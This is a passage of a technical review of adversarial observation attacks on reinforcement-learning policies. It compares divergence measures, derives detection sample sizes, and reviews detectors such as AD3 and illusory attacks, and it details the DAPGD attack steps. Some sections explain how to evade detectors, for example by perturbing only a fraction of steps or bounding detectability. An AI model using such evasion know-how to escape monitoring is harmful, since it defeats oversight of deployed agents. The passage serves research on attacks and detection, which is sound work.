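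For the 20-joint robot from the previous section, where every joint shifts by half a standard deviation, Δ is 0.5 × √20, or 2.24. The KL divergence is then 2.5, and the TV is 0.74, compared with a TV of 0.197 for a single joint.

The table shows the measures for four shifts of the mean steering command, with the standard deviation still at 0.2.

| Shift of the mean | Δ | BD | KL | JS | TV | 2-Wasserstein |
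|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 | 0.0003 | 0.020 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.030 | 0.197 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 0.337 | 0.683 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 3.125 | 12.500 | 0.676 | 0.988 | 1.0 |

The BD and the JS divergence are nearly equal for the two smaller shifts and differ clearly only for the larger ones. Between shifts of 0.4 and 1.0, the BD grows more than sixfold, while the JS divergence and the TV approach their upper limits. Compared with these two measures, the BD therefore responds most to large differences between policies, which is almost the opposite of the claim. The KL divergence grows in exact proportion to the BD.

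If two losses are increasing functions of the same Δ, their gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. DAPGD uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so against a fixed-covariance policy it would take the same steps from the same starting point whether the loss was the BD, the KL divergence, the JS divergence or total variation, apart from rounding errors.

Nielsen and Okamura extend the result to other families of distributions, including the multivariate Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails than the normal. The density must have a fixed scale and fall steadily with distance from its centre. The common ranking is therefore not limited to normal distributions, but the KL divergence is exactly four times the BD only for normal distributions.

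### How the Wasserstein distance weights the actions

If the covariance is fixed, the 2-Wasserstein distance is the straight-line distance between the means. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it does not divide each shift by the policy's spread, so the two distances can rank perturbations differently when actions have more than one dimension.

Suppose a car draws its velocity command with a standard deviation of 0.4 and its steering command with a standard deviation of 0.1. One perturbation moves the mean velocity command by 0.2, or half a standard deviation, and another moves the mean steering command by 0.1, or a full standard deviation. The Wasserstein distance is larger for the velocity change (0.2 versus 0.1), but the BD is larger for the steering change (0.125 versus 0.031), as are the KL divergence, the JS divergence and total variation.

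If the commands are independent and all have the same standard deviation σ, the Mahalanobis distance is the straight-line distance divided by σ, and all five measures rank the perturbations in the same order.

Neither weighting is always better. A command may vary little because the task requires the agent to control it precisely, and then dividing by the spread makes sense. But it may also vary little simply because training reduced the policy's randomness there. The Wasserstein distance depends instead on the units of the actions. If a steering command of 1 means 30 degrees, the shift in the running example has a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 in the original units and 3 in degrees.

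The Wasserstein distance also remains useful for deterministic policies, for which any change of action makes the BD infinite. It is 0.001 between a policy that always steers at 0 and one that always steers at 0.001, and 2 between a policy that always steers fully left and one that always steers fully right.

### Changes of spread

If a policy's spread can vary, an attack that compares only the means can miss a change. Doubling the standard deviation of the steering command from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves the mean at 0 but gives the BD of 0.112 from the previous section. The probability of a command beyond 0.6 in either direction rises from about 0.3 per cent to about 13 per cent.

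This change also affects the other four measures, but to different degrees. The table compares it with a perturbation that shifts the mean by 0.18 without changing the spread.

| Measure | Mean moves by 0.18 | Standard deviation doubles |
|---|---|---|
| BD | 0.101 | 0.112 |
| KL, clean distribution first | 0.405 | 0.318 |
| KL, perturbed distribution first | 0.405 | 0.807 |
| JS | 0.092 | 0.093 |
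| TV | 0.347 | 0.323 |
| 2-Wasserstein | 0.180 | 0.200 |

An attacker who maximised the BD or the Wasserstein distance would double the spread. One who maximised total variation, or the KL divergence from the clean distribution to the perturbed one, would shift the mean instead. The JS divergence is almost equal for the two changes. The choice of measure does affect the attack here, although neither change is small.

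The two KL values for the doubled spread differ because KL averages over whichever distribution comes first. Commands far from the centre, which were rare before the attack and are common after it, get more weight when the perturbed distribution comes first and count for little when the clean one does. If the attack halved the spread from 0.4 to 0.2 instead, the two KL values would swap, while the BD would still be 0.112.

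### Where the KL divergence is infinite

The KL divergence is infinite if the first distribution gives some probability to an action that the second rules out, whereas the BD is infinite only if the two distributions have no action in common.

Consider again the driver who tosses a coin at a fork in the road and the driver who always turns left. The KL divergence from the coin-tosser to the left-turner is infinite, because the coin-tosser sometimes turns right and the left-turner never does. In the other order it is ln 2, or 0.693. The BD is 0.347 in either order.

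Infinite values give a gradient attack no rate of change to follow, and an evaluator cannot average them with finite values. They also hide differences between policies. Suppose one policy turns right with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01, and compare each with a policy that always turns left. With the always-left policy as the second argument, both KL divergences are infinite, but the Bhattacharyya distances are 0.347 and 0.005, respectively.

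A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, and a normal distribution has a positive density everywhere, so the KL divergence is finite for these policies. It can still be very large when the first distribution gives a noticeable probability to an action that is almost impossible under the second.

There is also a general inequality between the two measures. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises. The KL divergence has order 1, and twice the BD has order ½, so

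KL ≥ 2 BD

in either order of p and q. A large BD therefore guarantees a large KL divergence, but a large KL divergence does not guarantee a large BD. In terms of size alone, the KL divergence always gives at least twice as large a number for the same change.

### New and rare actions

For small changes, the BD and the KL divergence both depend on the sum Σ d²/p, which divides each squared change by the action's original probability. The same change therefore adds more to the sum if the action was rare. A change of 0.01 adds 0.0002 if the original probability was 0.5, and 0.002 if it was 0.05.

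If the action had zero probability before the attack, its term in the approximation would require division by zero, so the BD has to be calculated from its definition. Suppose an action's probability rises from 0 to 0.01, while every other action keeps 99 per cent of its former probability. The new action adds nothing to the overlap, and the others together contribute √0.99, or about 0.995, so the BD is about 0.005.

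For comparison, suppose an agent has two equally likely actions, and an attack raises the probability of one from 0.50 to 0.51 and lowers the other to 0.49. The BC is √(0.50 × 0.51) + √(0.50 × 0.49), or 0.99995, and the BD is about 0.00005. The TV is 0.01 in both cases, because one hundredth of the probability has moved between actions, but the BD is about 100 times as large when that probability moves to a new action.

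| Measure | New action, 0 to 0.01 | Common action, 0.50 to 0.51 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BD | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 100 |
| JS | 0.0035 | 0.00005 | 70 |
| KL, clean distribution first | 0.0101 | 0.00020 | 50 |
| KL, perturbed distribution first | infinite | 0.00020 | infinite |
| TV | 0.0100 | 0.01000 | 1 |

The BD's response to a new action is the best support for the claim that it picks up slight differences. Taking a new action one time in a hundred is a small change by most standards, and the BD gives it far more weight than an equally small change to a common action. But the JS divergence does much the same, and so does the KL divergence with the clean distribution first. With the perturbed distribution first, the KL divergence gives the new action even more weight than the BD does.

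The BD also changes little if the action was very unlikely instead of impossible. It is 0.0041 when the action's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, and 0.0049 when it rises from one in a million to 0.01. For the same two changes, the KL divergence with the perturbed distribution first is 0.036 and 0.082, and it keeps growing as the original probability shrinks. The BD in this example cannot exceed about 0.005, however unlikely the action was at the start.

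The Wasserstein distance differs again, because it depends on where the new action lies. Suppose a car always steers at 0, and an attack makes it steer fully right, at 1, 1% of the time. The Wasserstein distance is √0.01, or 0.1, the same as for the shift in the running example. If the new action is 0.05 instead of 1, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.005. The BD is 0.005 in both cases, since it does not depend on how far apart two actions are. The probability of such a rare action is not enough to determine whether it is harmless or disastrous.

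### How far the BD and total variation can disagree

The example of the new action raises the question of how much the BD can vary when the TV stays the same. The answer comes from two inequalities:

H² ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − BC²)

*Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance* (2020) includes a short proof that the squared Hellinger distance is at most the TV. For any action, the difference of two probabilities factors as

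|p − q| = |√p − √q| · (√p + √q)

The difference of two square roots is never larger than their sum, so (√p − √q)² is at most |p − q|. Summing over all actions and halving gives H² ≤ TV.

The upper bound uses the same factorisation, as in *One-Bit Distributed Mean Estimation with Unknown Variance* (2025). The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products by the separate sums of squares. Here the squared differences of the roots add up to 2 − 2BC, and the squared sums of the roots add up to 2 + 2BC. This gives

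TV² ≤ ¼ (2 − 2BC)(2 + 2BC) = 1 − BC²

In the running example, H² is 0.031, the TV is 0.197 and √(1 − BC²) is 0.246. Someone who knew only the BD, 0.03125, could therefore conclude that the attack changed the probability of any event, such as steering right or issuing a command above 0.3, by at most 24.6 percentage points.

The KL divergence provides similar guarantees. *On f-Divergences* (2018) compares two of them, Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality:

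TV ≤ √(KL/2) and TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL))

Pinsker's bound is tighter than the Bretagnolle-Huber bound for KL divergences up to about 1.59. In the running example, Pinsker's bound is 0.250 and the Bretagnolle-Huber bound is 0.343. The bound from the BC is slightly tighter than both. It is always the tightest of the three for fixed-covariance policies whose means differ, because 1 − BC² then equals 1 − exp(−KL/2), which is less than both KL/2 and 1 − exp(−KL).

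Rearranged for the BD, the two inequalities become

−½ ln(1 − TV²) ≤ BD ≤ −ln(1 − TV)

With a TV of 0.01, the BD must lie between 0.00005 and 0.01005, so its largest possible value is about 200 times its smallest. Sason gives distributions that reach both limits. The smallest BD occurs when two actions with nearly equal probabilities swap them, for example when 0.495 and 0.505 become 0.505 and 0.495. The largest occurs when the attack removes one action and gives its probability to another that the clean policy never takes, for example when 0.01, 0.99 and 0 become 0, 0.99 and 0.01.

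Duan and colleagues' claim therefore holds best for agents that choose from a list of actions. If an attack makes an almost impossible action slightly possible, the BD rises much more than it would if the probability of a common action changed by the same amount. Unlike the KL divergence, the BD always stays finite as long as the policies share some action. It also changes when the spread of a distribution changes, which a comparison of means would miss. None of these advantages applies to a fixed-covariance policy, because an attack can only move the mean, and the BD then ranks every possible shift in the same order as the KL divergence, the JS divergence and total variation.

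## Telling two policies apart from their actions

The BD also limits how reliably an observer can tell which of two policies produced a series of actions. In the running example, suppose an observer knows both steering distributions, the clean one with mean 0 and the shifted one with mean 0.1, and considers them equally likely. The observer sees some commands and must decide which distribution they came from.

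### How many actions an observer needs

The best rule is to choose the distribution that makes the observed actions more probable. After one action, the observer is wrong if the action came from the distribution that gave it the lower probability, so

error = ½ Σ min( p(a), q(a) )

The smaller of two numbers is never greater than their geometric mean, and the error is therefore at most half the BC. For n independent actions the coefficients multiply, as they do for independent commands, which gives

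error ≤ ½ BCⁿ = ½ exp(−n · BD)

Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, call the single-action bound folklore. A matching lower bound follows from the inequality TV ≤ √(1 − BC²), because the best rule's error equals (1 − TV)/2:

error ≥ ½ ( 1 − √(1 − BC²ⁿ) )

For the steering policy, the best rule is to average the n commands and choose the shifted distribution if the average is above 0.05. The average has a standard deviation of 0.2/√n, so the exact error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds √n/4.

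| Commands seen | Lower bound | Exact error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.7% | 40.1% | 48.5% |
| 10 | 15.9% | 21.5% | 36.6% |
| 27 | 4.9% | 9.7% | 21.5% |
| 44 | 1.6% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| 74 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 5.0% |

Guessing the policy from one command is hardly more accurate than tossing a coin. The minimum number of commands needed for an error of at most 5 per cent is 44. The lower bound shows that fewer than 27 can't be enough, and the upper bound shows that 74 are enough.

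For fixed-covariance policies, the number of actions needed to tell them apart is inversely proportional to the BD, apart from rounding. Halving the shift from 0.1 to 0.05 divides the BD by four and raises the number of actions needed from 44 to 174. With the original shift and a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.2, a single action would identify the distribution with an error of 0.6 per cent. An attack that maximises the BD, like that of Duan and colleagues, therefore tends to make the agent's actions easier to recognise as abnormal, at least for an observer who knows what the agent should have seen.

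### Rare attacks and unknown distributions

Equal odds are unrealistic if attacks are rare. If an attacker interferes with one episode in a thousand, an observer who never raises an alarm is wrong in only 0.1 per cent of episodes, so a useful detector must do better than that. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) show in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that the squared Hellinger distance does not determine the number of samples needed in this setting, even roughly. The same argument applies to the BD.

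Their example compares a distribution that never produces some outcome with one that occasionally does. Suppose one policy never brakes and the other brakes 1 per cent of the time, the prior odds are 999 to 1 against an attack, and the observer wants an overall error of 0.01 per cent. The BD is 0.005 whichever policy is the clean one, but the number of actions the observer needs differs. If the attack introduces braking, 230 actions are enough, because a single instance of braking proves there is an attack. If the clean policy brakes and the attack stops it, the observer needs 917 actions, because the absence of braking has to outweigh the prior odds.

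The calculation also assumes that the observer knows both distributions. A defender knows the clean policy but can only guess how an attacker will change it. *Robust* testing replaces each distribution with a set of candidates, and *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) measures how many samples are needed for the pair, one from each set, that is hardest to tell apart. If an attack could shift the mean steering command by 0.05 to 0.1, the observer would have to plan for 0.05 and collect 174 commands.

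### Along a trajectory

The 44 commands in the example all follow the same observation, but a moving car gets a new observation after every command. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode. For an observer who knows the true states, an attacked agent behaves like a second policy π′, which gives each true state the action distribution that the agent has under attack. (This assumes that the perturbation depends only on the current state.)

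The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and of the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under π and π′, so they cancel when the observer compares the two. Writing BC(s) for the coefficient between the two action distributions in state s, the coefficient for whole trajectories is

BC(trajectory) = E[ BC(s₁) · BC(s₂) · … · BC(s_T) ]

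The expectation E averages over the trajectories of a third policy, whose action probabilities are proportional to √(ππ′). In the steering example, this policy steers with a mean of 0.05. If the BC is 0.969 in every state, the trajectory coefficient is 0.969^T. The sample-size calculation then still holds, even though the states now depend on earlier actions.

When two policies differ more in some states than in others, how easily an observer can tell them apart depends on which states they visit. Suppose that one drive in ten reaches an icy stretch where the two policies have no action in common, and that they are identical everywhere else. The Bhattacharyya coefficient between their trajectory distributions is 0.9 and the distance is 0.105, because nine drives out of ten give an observer no evidence about which policy is driving. Averaging the distance between their action distributions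 over the visited states would instead give infinity, because that distance is infinite on the ice.

*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) splits the squared Hellinger distance between trajectories into an exact sum over time steps. Each term is the squared distance between the two policies' action distributions in a state, weighted and then averaged over the second policy's trajectories. The weight is the square root of the probability of the history so far under the first policy divided by its probability under the second. A state that only one policy can reach adds nothing to the sum, because the earlier actions already identify the policy.

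A simpler summary is the average per-state distance over a chosen set of states. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) does this with the total variation distance to measure how much a policy changes during training. The average can use the states met in training, the states a fixed policy visits in the long run, or all states equally. This choice can change the result a great deal, because the icy stretch might make up half of all possible states but a tiny share of those the car visits. None of these averages gives the observer's probability of error.

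### Estimating the overlap

Some policies have no closed formula for the BC, for example those that mix several normal distributions. If a computer can still evaluate both densities, it can use the identity

BC = average of √( p(a)/q(a) ) over actions drawn from q

The evaluator draws N actions from q, computes √(p/q) for each and takes the mean to estimate the Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC). The average of p/q under q is at most 1, so the variance of each term is at most 1 − BC² and never exceeds 1, however different the policies are. The variance of ln(p/q), whose average is used to estimate the KL divergence, has no such limit.

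In the running example, 100 draws give a standard error of about 0.025, nearly as large as the BD of 0.031. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the BD takes about 6,600 draws. An evaluator who can sample from both policies may get a more precise estimate by drawing half the actions from each and averaging the ratio of √(pq) to (p + q)/2. This ratio always lies between 0 and 1, and its variance is at most BC(1 − BC), about half the previous variance.

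Taking the logarithm makes the estimated BD too high on average. The curve of −ln x bends upwards, so underestimating the BC raises the estimated BD by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it (Jensen's inequality). The bias is roughly (exp(2BD) − 1)/(2N), which is only 0.0003 for 100 draws in the running example. But if the standard deviation is 0.02, the BD is 3.125 and the standard error of the estimated BC from 100 draws is more than twice the BC. The estimate is then useless, because almost all the overlap comes from commands that q rarely produces.

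An observer who sees only actions has no densities to evaluate. The usual approach is to divide the actions into bins and compare how often each policy uses each bin. With too few bins the estimate misses real differences, as the data processing inequality implies. With too many, chance differences in the counts look like differences between the policies. If both sets of n actions come from the same policy, the true BD is 0, but with K well-filled bins the estimate averages about

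(K − 1)/(4n)

With 10 bins and 100 commands from each policy, this is 0.0225, almost three quarters of the BD that the attack produces in the running example. If the bins are so narrow that no two commands share one, the estimated BD is infinite.

More action dimensions make the problem much worse. A grid with ten bins per dimension has 100 cells for the car's velocity and steering, and 10²⁰ for a robot with 20 joints. Empty bins are also a reason to avoid the KL divergence. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) compares policies by the states they reach. As a baseline, it uses ten bins per dimension with the total variation distance, chosen because so many of the bins were empty.

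The distance is even harder to compute for diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action through many small denoising steps. Sampling an action is easy, but its probability density depends on every sequence of steps that could have led to it, so neither the closed formula nor the average of density ratios is practical.

It is still possible to bound the BD from samples. Any classifier trained to tell the two policies' actions apart has an error e at least as high as the best rule's. If e is below one half, rearranging the lower bound on the error gives

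BC ≤ 2√( e(1 − e) )

In the steering example, a classifier with the lowest possible error, 40.1 per cent, would give a lower bound of 0.020 on the BD, about two thirds of its true value. An evaluator can get an upper bound by comparing the full sequences of denoising steps instead of the final actions. When each step adds normally distributed noise, the density of a sequence is easy to compute, and by the data processing inequality, the BD between the final actions is no larger than the BD between the sequences.

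### AD3, a detector that watches actions

In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues (2021) built the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD3), which uses only the order of the agent's actions, not its observations. In normal play, the probability that one action follows another is similar from episode to episode. AD3 relies on this regularity, which an attack disrupts.

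Before deployment, the agent plays 12 episodes in a safe environment, from which AD3 builds a table of how often each action follows each other action. The agent then plays another 24 clean episodes, which AD3 uses to set an alarm threshold. During use, AD3 builds the same kind of table for the current episode and computes the KL divergence between the two tables at every step. It raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds the threshold by enough during a window of time. For the game Pong, AD3 skips the first 400 steps, when the new table is still unstable, and uses a window of 200 steps.

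These numbers are much larger than the 44 commands in the steering example, where the ideal observer knows both distributions and the state. AD3 has to fill a table from scratch and has no information about the game state. A game with six actions has 36 possible pairs, so the bin-count problem applies here too.

The tests covered three Atari games, three training algorithms and five attacks with a budget of 0.01, with ten episodes per combination. In Pong, AD3 caught every attack and raised no false alarms. In Freeway, it did the same in 12 of 15 combinations, but caught only half of the attacked episodes in the worst one. In Breakout, its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, fell to 0.7 against four of the attacks on a DQN agent and to 0.2 against the fifth. The abstract's claim that the method detects all known adversarial perturbations against such policies is therefore too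 strong.

Tekgul and colleagues explain both weaknesses. Some Freeway attacks changed as few as 20 to 30 per cent of the agent's actions, so its return stayed high and AD3 had little to detect. Attacked Breakout episodes could end after 112 steps, before the table had stabilised.

Tekgul and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows about AD3 could perturb the observations less often to avoid detection. In the steering example, if the attacker shifts the mean by 0.1 on a random tenth of the steps, the BD between the clean distribution and the resulting mixture is about 0.00034, roughly a ninetieth of its value when every step is shifted. The best observer then needs about 4,000 commands for a 5 per cent error, about 400 of them from perturbed observations. An attacker who has to disturb only a few critical moments can finish long before that. Tekgul and colleagues point out that less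 frequent attacks usually do less damage, but they left attacks on a small number of chosen states for later work.

### Attacks with a limit on detectability

In *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022), the attacker minimises the victim's return but must also limit how detectable the attack is, by keeping the KL divergence between clean and attacked trajectories below ε. A trajectory here consists of the observations the victim receives and the actions it takes, so the limit covers everything the victim could use to detect the attack.

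The victim cannot detect the attack from its own action probabilities, because it still draws its actions from π(a | o′), as its policy prescribes for the observation it has received. In the formulas of Franzmeyer and colleagues, the same action probabilities appear in both trajectory densities and cancel. The victim can detect the attack only from the false observations, for example if they violate the physics of the environment. The BD between the clean and perturbed action distributions measures what an outside observer with access to the true observation could learn, and it may be large even when the victim cannot detect the attack.

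A small example from the paper has two starting states, with probabilities ⅓ and ⅔. The attacker always lies about the first state but lies about the second only half the time, so the victim sees both states at their normal frequencies. This makes ε equal to 0, and no test on the victim's observations and actions can detect the attack. If the attacker always lied about both states, the victim would see the rarer one too often. For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues used symmetries of the environment to choose a false starting point, then generated the later observations with the true dynamics.

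If ε is above 0, the protection weakens as the victim sees more episodes. The KL divergence is at least twice the BD, so a limit on the KL divergence also limits the BD. With ε = 0.1, a victim that sees one episode and considers both cases equally likely will be wrong at least 34 per cent of the time. After 20 independent episodes, the limit on the total KL divergence is 2, and the guaranteed minimum error falls to 3.5 per cent.

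Training an illusory attack involves increasing a penalty when the estimated divergence is above ε and reducing it otherwise. The estimate comes from sampled trajectories and is too high on average because of Jensen's inequality, which makes the attacker more cautious. The victims used a detector that learns the environment's normal dynamics and adds up its anomaly scores over time. With an alarm threshold that gave 3 per cent false positives, the detector caught the older attacks nearly 100 per cent of the time across four control tasks, but caught the illusory attacks very rarely.

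However, Franzmeyer and colleagues had adjusted ε to the sensitivity of this detector, so another detector might do better. Their human study is also limited because it had only ten participants. The participants recognised the older attacks but showed no statistically significant ability to tell illusory attacks from normal videos, though a modest ability could easily have gone unnoticed in such a small group.

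The attacker in these experiments also knows how the environment behaves. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an attacker who must learn this by watching the system and then feeds the agent false data from an estimated model. The agent tries to detect the attack as its record of the episode grows.

### Later detectors, and the missing one

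Most later detectors look for anomalies in the observations. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AD3 alongside methods that check the continuity of successive observations or measure how far path-planning data depart from their normal pattern. *PolicyGuard* (2026) detects backdoors, hidden triggers that make an agent misbehave, by estimating uncertainty from sampled trajectories. Its performance fell noticeably with fewer than 64 samples.

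*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) provides a common test for detectors that score each step of a trajectory. It simulates observation faults by editing stored episodes, so the recorded actions are still the agent's responses to the original observations. This is a fair test for detectors that examine observations, but a detector like AD3 would find nothing, because the fault doesn't affect the recorded actions.

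The method closest to the ideal outside observer is in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024), which checks whether an opponent is still following a known policy. After each action, the method adds one minus the probability that the policy gave that action to a running error total, and subtracts a correction so that ordinary randomness does not build up. It assumes that an opponent who has left the policy is equally likely to take any action, which poorly describes an attacker who picks the perturbation on purpose.

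No published detector of observation attacks appears to use the Bhattacharyya distance or the Hellinger distance. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) uses the Hellinger distance to measure how much attacks change the states that simulated sumo robots visit, and finds that the changes are smaller when the attacks are more tightly limited. But it uses the distance to measure stealth and sets no alarm threshold.

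*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) applies detectors based on the Hellinger distance to a different problem. It tries to identify policies that score well on a flawed reward but do badly at the real task. The detectors measure the distance between an unknown policy's actions and a trusted policy's at each step, then take either the mean or the range of these distances. The table gives the chance that a detector ranks a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

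| Task | Mean JS | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Traffic merging, wrong scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Traffic merging, wrong goal | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID response, wrong goal | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The mean JS divergence and the mean Hellinger distance score the same on three of the five tasks, as one might expect, because the two measures are so similar for small differences. On the COVID task, switching from the mean to the range of the Hellinger distance raises the score by almost 29 points, twice the gain from replacing the JS divergence with the Hellinger distance. How a detector combines the steps of an episode may therefore matter more than which distance it uses.

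## How an attack uses the distance

DAPGD is projected gradient descent with the Bhattacharyya distance as its loss. At each time step of an episode, the attacker takes the clean observation o and looks for a nearby observation o′ that makes the agent's action distribution overlap as little as possible with the original one. Duan and colleagues carry out the search in five steps:

1. Add a little random noise to the clean observation. Each sensor reading gets its own draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.001.
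2. Run the policy network on o′ and compute the BD between π(· | o′) and π(· | o).
3. Compute the gradient of the BD with respect to o′.
4. Move every reading by 2/255, or about 0.0078, in the direction that the sign of its gradient indicates.
5. If a reading is now more than 0.1 from its clean value, put it back at that limit.

The attack repeats steps 2 to 5 either 50 or 100 times, and the agent then receives the final o′. The network's weights stay the same throughout. Each repetition needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, which takes little compute for the small networks in these experiments (two hidden layers of 64 nodes).

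### A misprint in the projection

Step 5 above is the standard projection, but the pseudocode that Duan and colleagues printed has a different line:

o′ ← o′ + clip(o′ − o, −ε, ε)

Here clip cuts off any change larger than the budget ε. The standard projection adds the clipped change to the clean observation instead:

o′ ← o + clip(o′ − o, −ε, ε)

This agrees with the description of PGD in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), where every update ends inside the permitted region.

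The printed line would double any change within the budget and add another 0.1 to any change beyond it. A reading that kept moving in one direction would exceed the budget on the third repetition. After 50 repetitions it would be about 5.2 from its clean value, or 52 times the budget.

This is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper states the limit correctly when it defines the attacker's goal. The code probably didn't contain the error, since DAPGD did only slightly more damage than the strongest of the other attacks. A reimplementation should still not copy the pseudocode, or the update formula in the main text, which omits the projection. Without a projection, fifty steps of 2/255 could move a reading by 0.39.

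### Why the search needs a random start

For a fixed-covariance policy with one action, the BD is (μ(o′) − μ(o))²/8σ². Differentiating with respect to the perturbed observation gives

∇BD = (μ(o′) − μ(o)) / 4σ² · ∇μ(o′)

The fraction depends on how far the mean has already moved, and ∇μ(o′) is the rate at which the mean responds to each reading. With several actions, the formula becomes

∇BD = ¼ Mᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(o′) − μ(o))

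where Σ is the covariance matrix and M is the table of rates at which each action's mean responds to each reading.

At the clean observation the mean has not moved, so the gradient of the BD is zero. The same is true of any smooth policy, including a softmax policy, because the BD is 0 at the clean observation and can't be negative, which makes that point a minimum. The sign of zero is zero, so an attack that steps by the sign of the gradient would never move if it started there.

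The noise in step 1 solves this problem. It changes the mean only slightly, so the gradient is small, but the attack uses only the gradient's sign and so takes a full step of 2/255. An attack that moved in proportion to the gradient would start much more slowly.

### A car with two sensor readings

Suppose a car has two sensor readings, x and y, and its mean steering command is 2x − y, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The clean readings are x = 0.3 and y = 0.6, so the mean command is 0. The attacker uses the same budget and step size as Duan and colleagues.

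Suppose the random start raises x by 0.001 and y by 0.0005. The mean rises by 2 × 0.001 − 0.0005, or 0.0015. The mean responds to x at a rate of 2 and to y at a rate of −1, so the gradient is

0.0015 / (4 × 0.2²) · (2, −1) = (0.019, −0.009)

The attack therefore raises x and lowers y. Each step adds about 0.0235 to the mean command, until the readings reach their limits.

| Steps taken | Change in x | Change in y | Shift of the mean | BD |
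|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.000007 |
| 1 | 0.0088 | −0.0073 | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 0.0481 | −0.0466 | 0.143 | 0.064 |
| 12 | 0.0951 | −0.0936 | 0.284 | 0.252 |
| 13 | 0.1000 | −0.1000 | 0.300 | 0.281 |

After 13 steps, both readings are at the limit of the perturbation budget. No permitted perturbation moves the mean further than 0.3, so the attack has found the maximum. Each remaining step pushes both readings past the limit, and the projection brings them back.

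The random start determines which way the car steers. If the noise had lowered the mean instead of raising it, the attack would have lowered x and raised y. The mean would have moved to −0.3, and the BD would again have been 0.281, because equal shifts to the left and right give the same distance.

DAPGD draws new noise at every time step. Against this policy, it would push the car right or left with equal probability each time, so many of the pushes would cancel out. Over 20 time steps, the average shift would typically be about 0.07 in either direction, even though each shift had the maximum size of 0.3. An attacker who wanted to push the car steadily to one side could start each search from the perturbation found at the previous time step.

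An attack on a curved policy can also get stuck at a local maximum. Suppose the mean command is x + 5x² and the clean reading is 0. Raising x to 0.1 moves the mean to 0.15, with a BD of 0.070, while lowering x to −0.1 moves the mean only to −0.05, with a BD of 0.008. An attack that starts slightly below 0 follows the gradient down to −0.1 and stays there, so about half of runs end at one ninth of the maximum distance. Running the search several times and keeping the result with the largest BD would usually solve this. A wider random start can also help, because it may put the first point beyond a local dip in the BD. The PGD in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* starts at a random point in the permitted region, whereas DAPGD's starting noise is about a hundredth of the budget.

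### Attacking sampled actions

Duan and colleagues contrast DAPGD with PGD on the squared difference between one clean and one perturbed action. The two sampled actions are

a = μ(o) + σn₁ and a′ = μ(o′) + σn₂

where n₁ and n₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. To get a gradient, the attacker treats both draws as fixed numbers, a technique known as reparameterisation. The gradient of the squared difference is then

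∇(a′ − a)² = 2(a′ − a) · ∇μ(o′)

This gradient has the same form as the gradient of the BD, but with the difference between two random actions in place of the difference between the means. If the attack has already moved the mean to the right, this gradient points further right only when a′ lies to the right of a. For a shift of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, that happens about 64 per cent of the time. In the other 36 per cent, the attack steps back towards the clean distribution.

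The chance of a correct step depends on how far the mean has moved. In the example with two readings, it rises from barely above 50 per cent at the start to 86 per cent at the edge of the budget. If the attacker draws new actions at every step, the attack needs about 34 steps on average to reach the edge, compared with 13 for DAPGD. After reaching the edge, it steps backwards about one time in seven and usually returns to it on the next step.

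Sampling therefore makes the attack slower, but 50 or 100 steps are usually enough to make up for it in this example. The slowdown also shrinks as the policy becomes less random. With a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.2, a shift of 0.1 gives the correct sign more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Duan and colleagues also argue that an attack on a single action may have little effect on a continuous policy, because the agent can choose a neighbouring action instead. This doesn't apply to a fixed-covariance policy, where moving the mean changes the probabilities of all the actions together, so the attack cannot suppress one steering angle without affecting the neighbouring angles. They add that several quite different actions may be good in the same situation, such as passing an obstacle on either side, but this fits a policy with several peaks better than a normal distribution, which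 has only one.

### Averaging the draws, or using the means

An attack can reduce the noise by drawing several pairs of actions and averaging their gradients. *Torchattacks* (2020), a paper on a software library of attacks for image classifiers, describes this method under the name EOTPGD. EOT stands for expectation over transformation, an approach that Athalye and colleagues proposed in 2018 for attacking models whose output is random. At each step, EOTPGD runs the model m times on the same input, averages the m gradients and takes the sign of the average.

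In the steering example with a shift of 0.1, averaging over m pairs of actions gives the correct sign with probability Φ(0.354√m), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Pairs of actions | Chance of the correct sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 22 | 95% |

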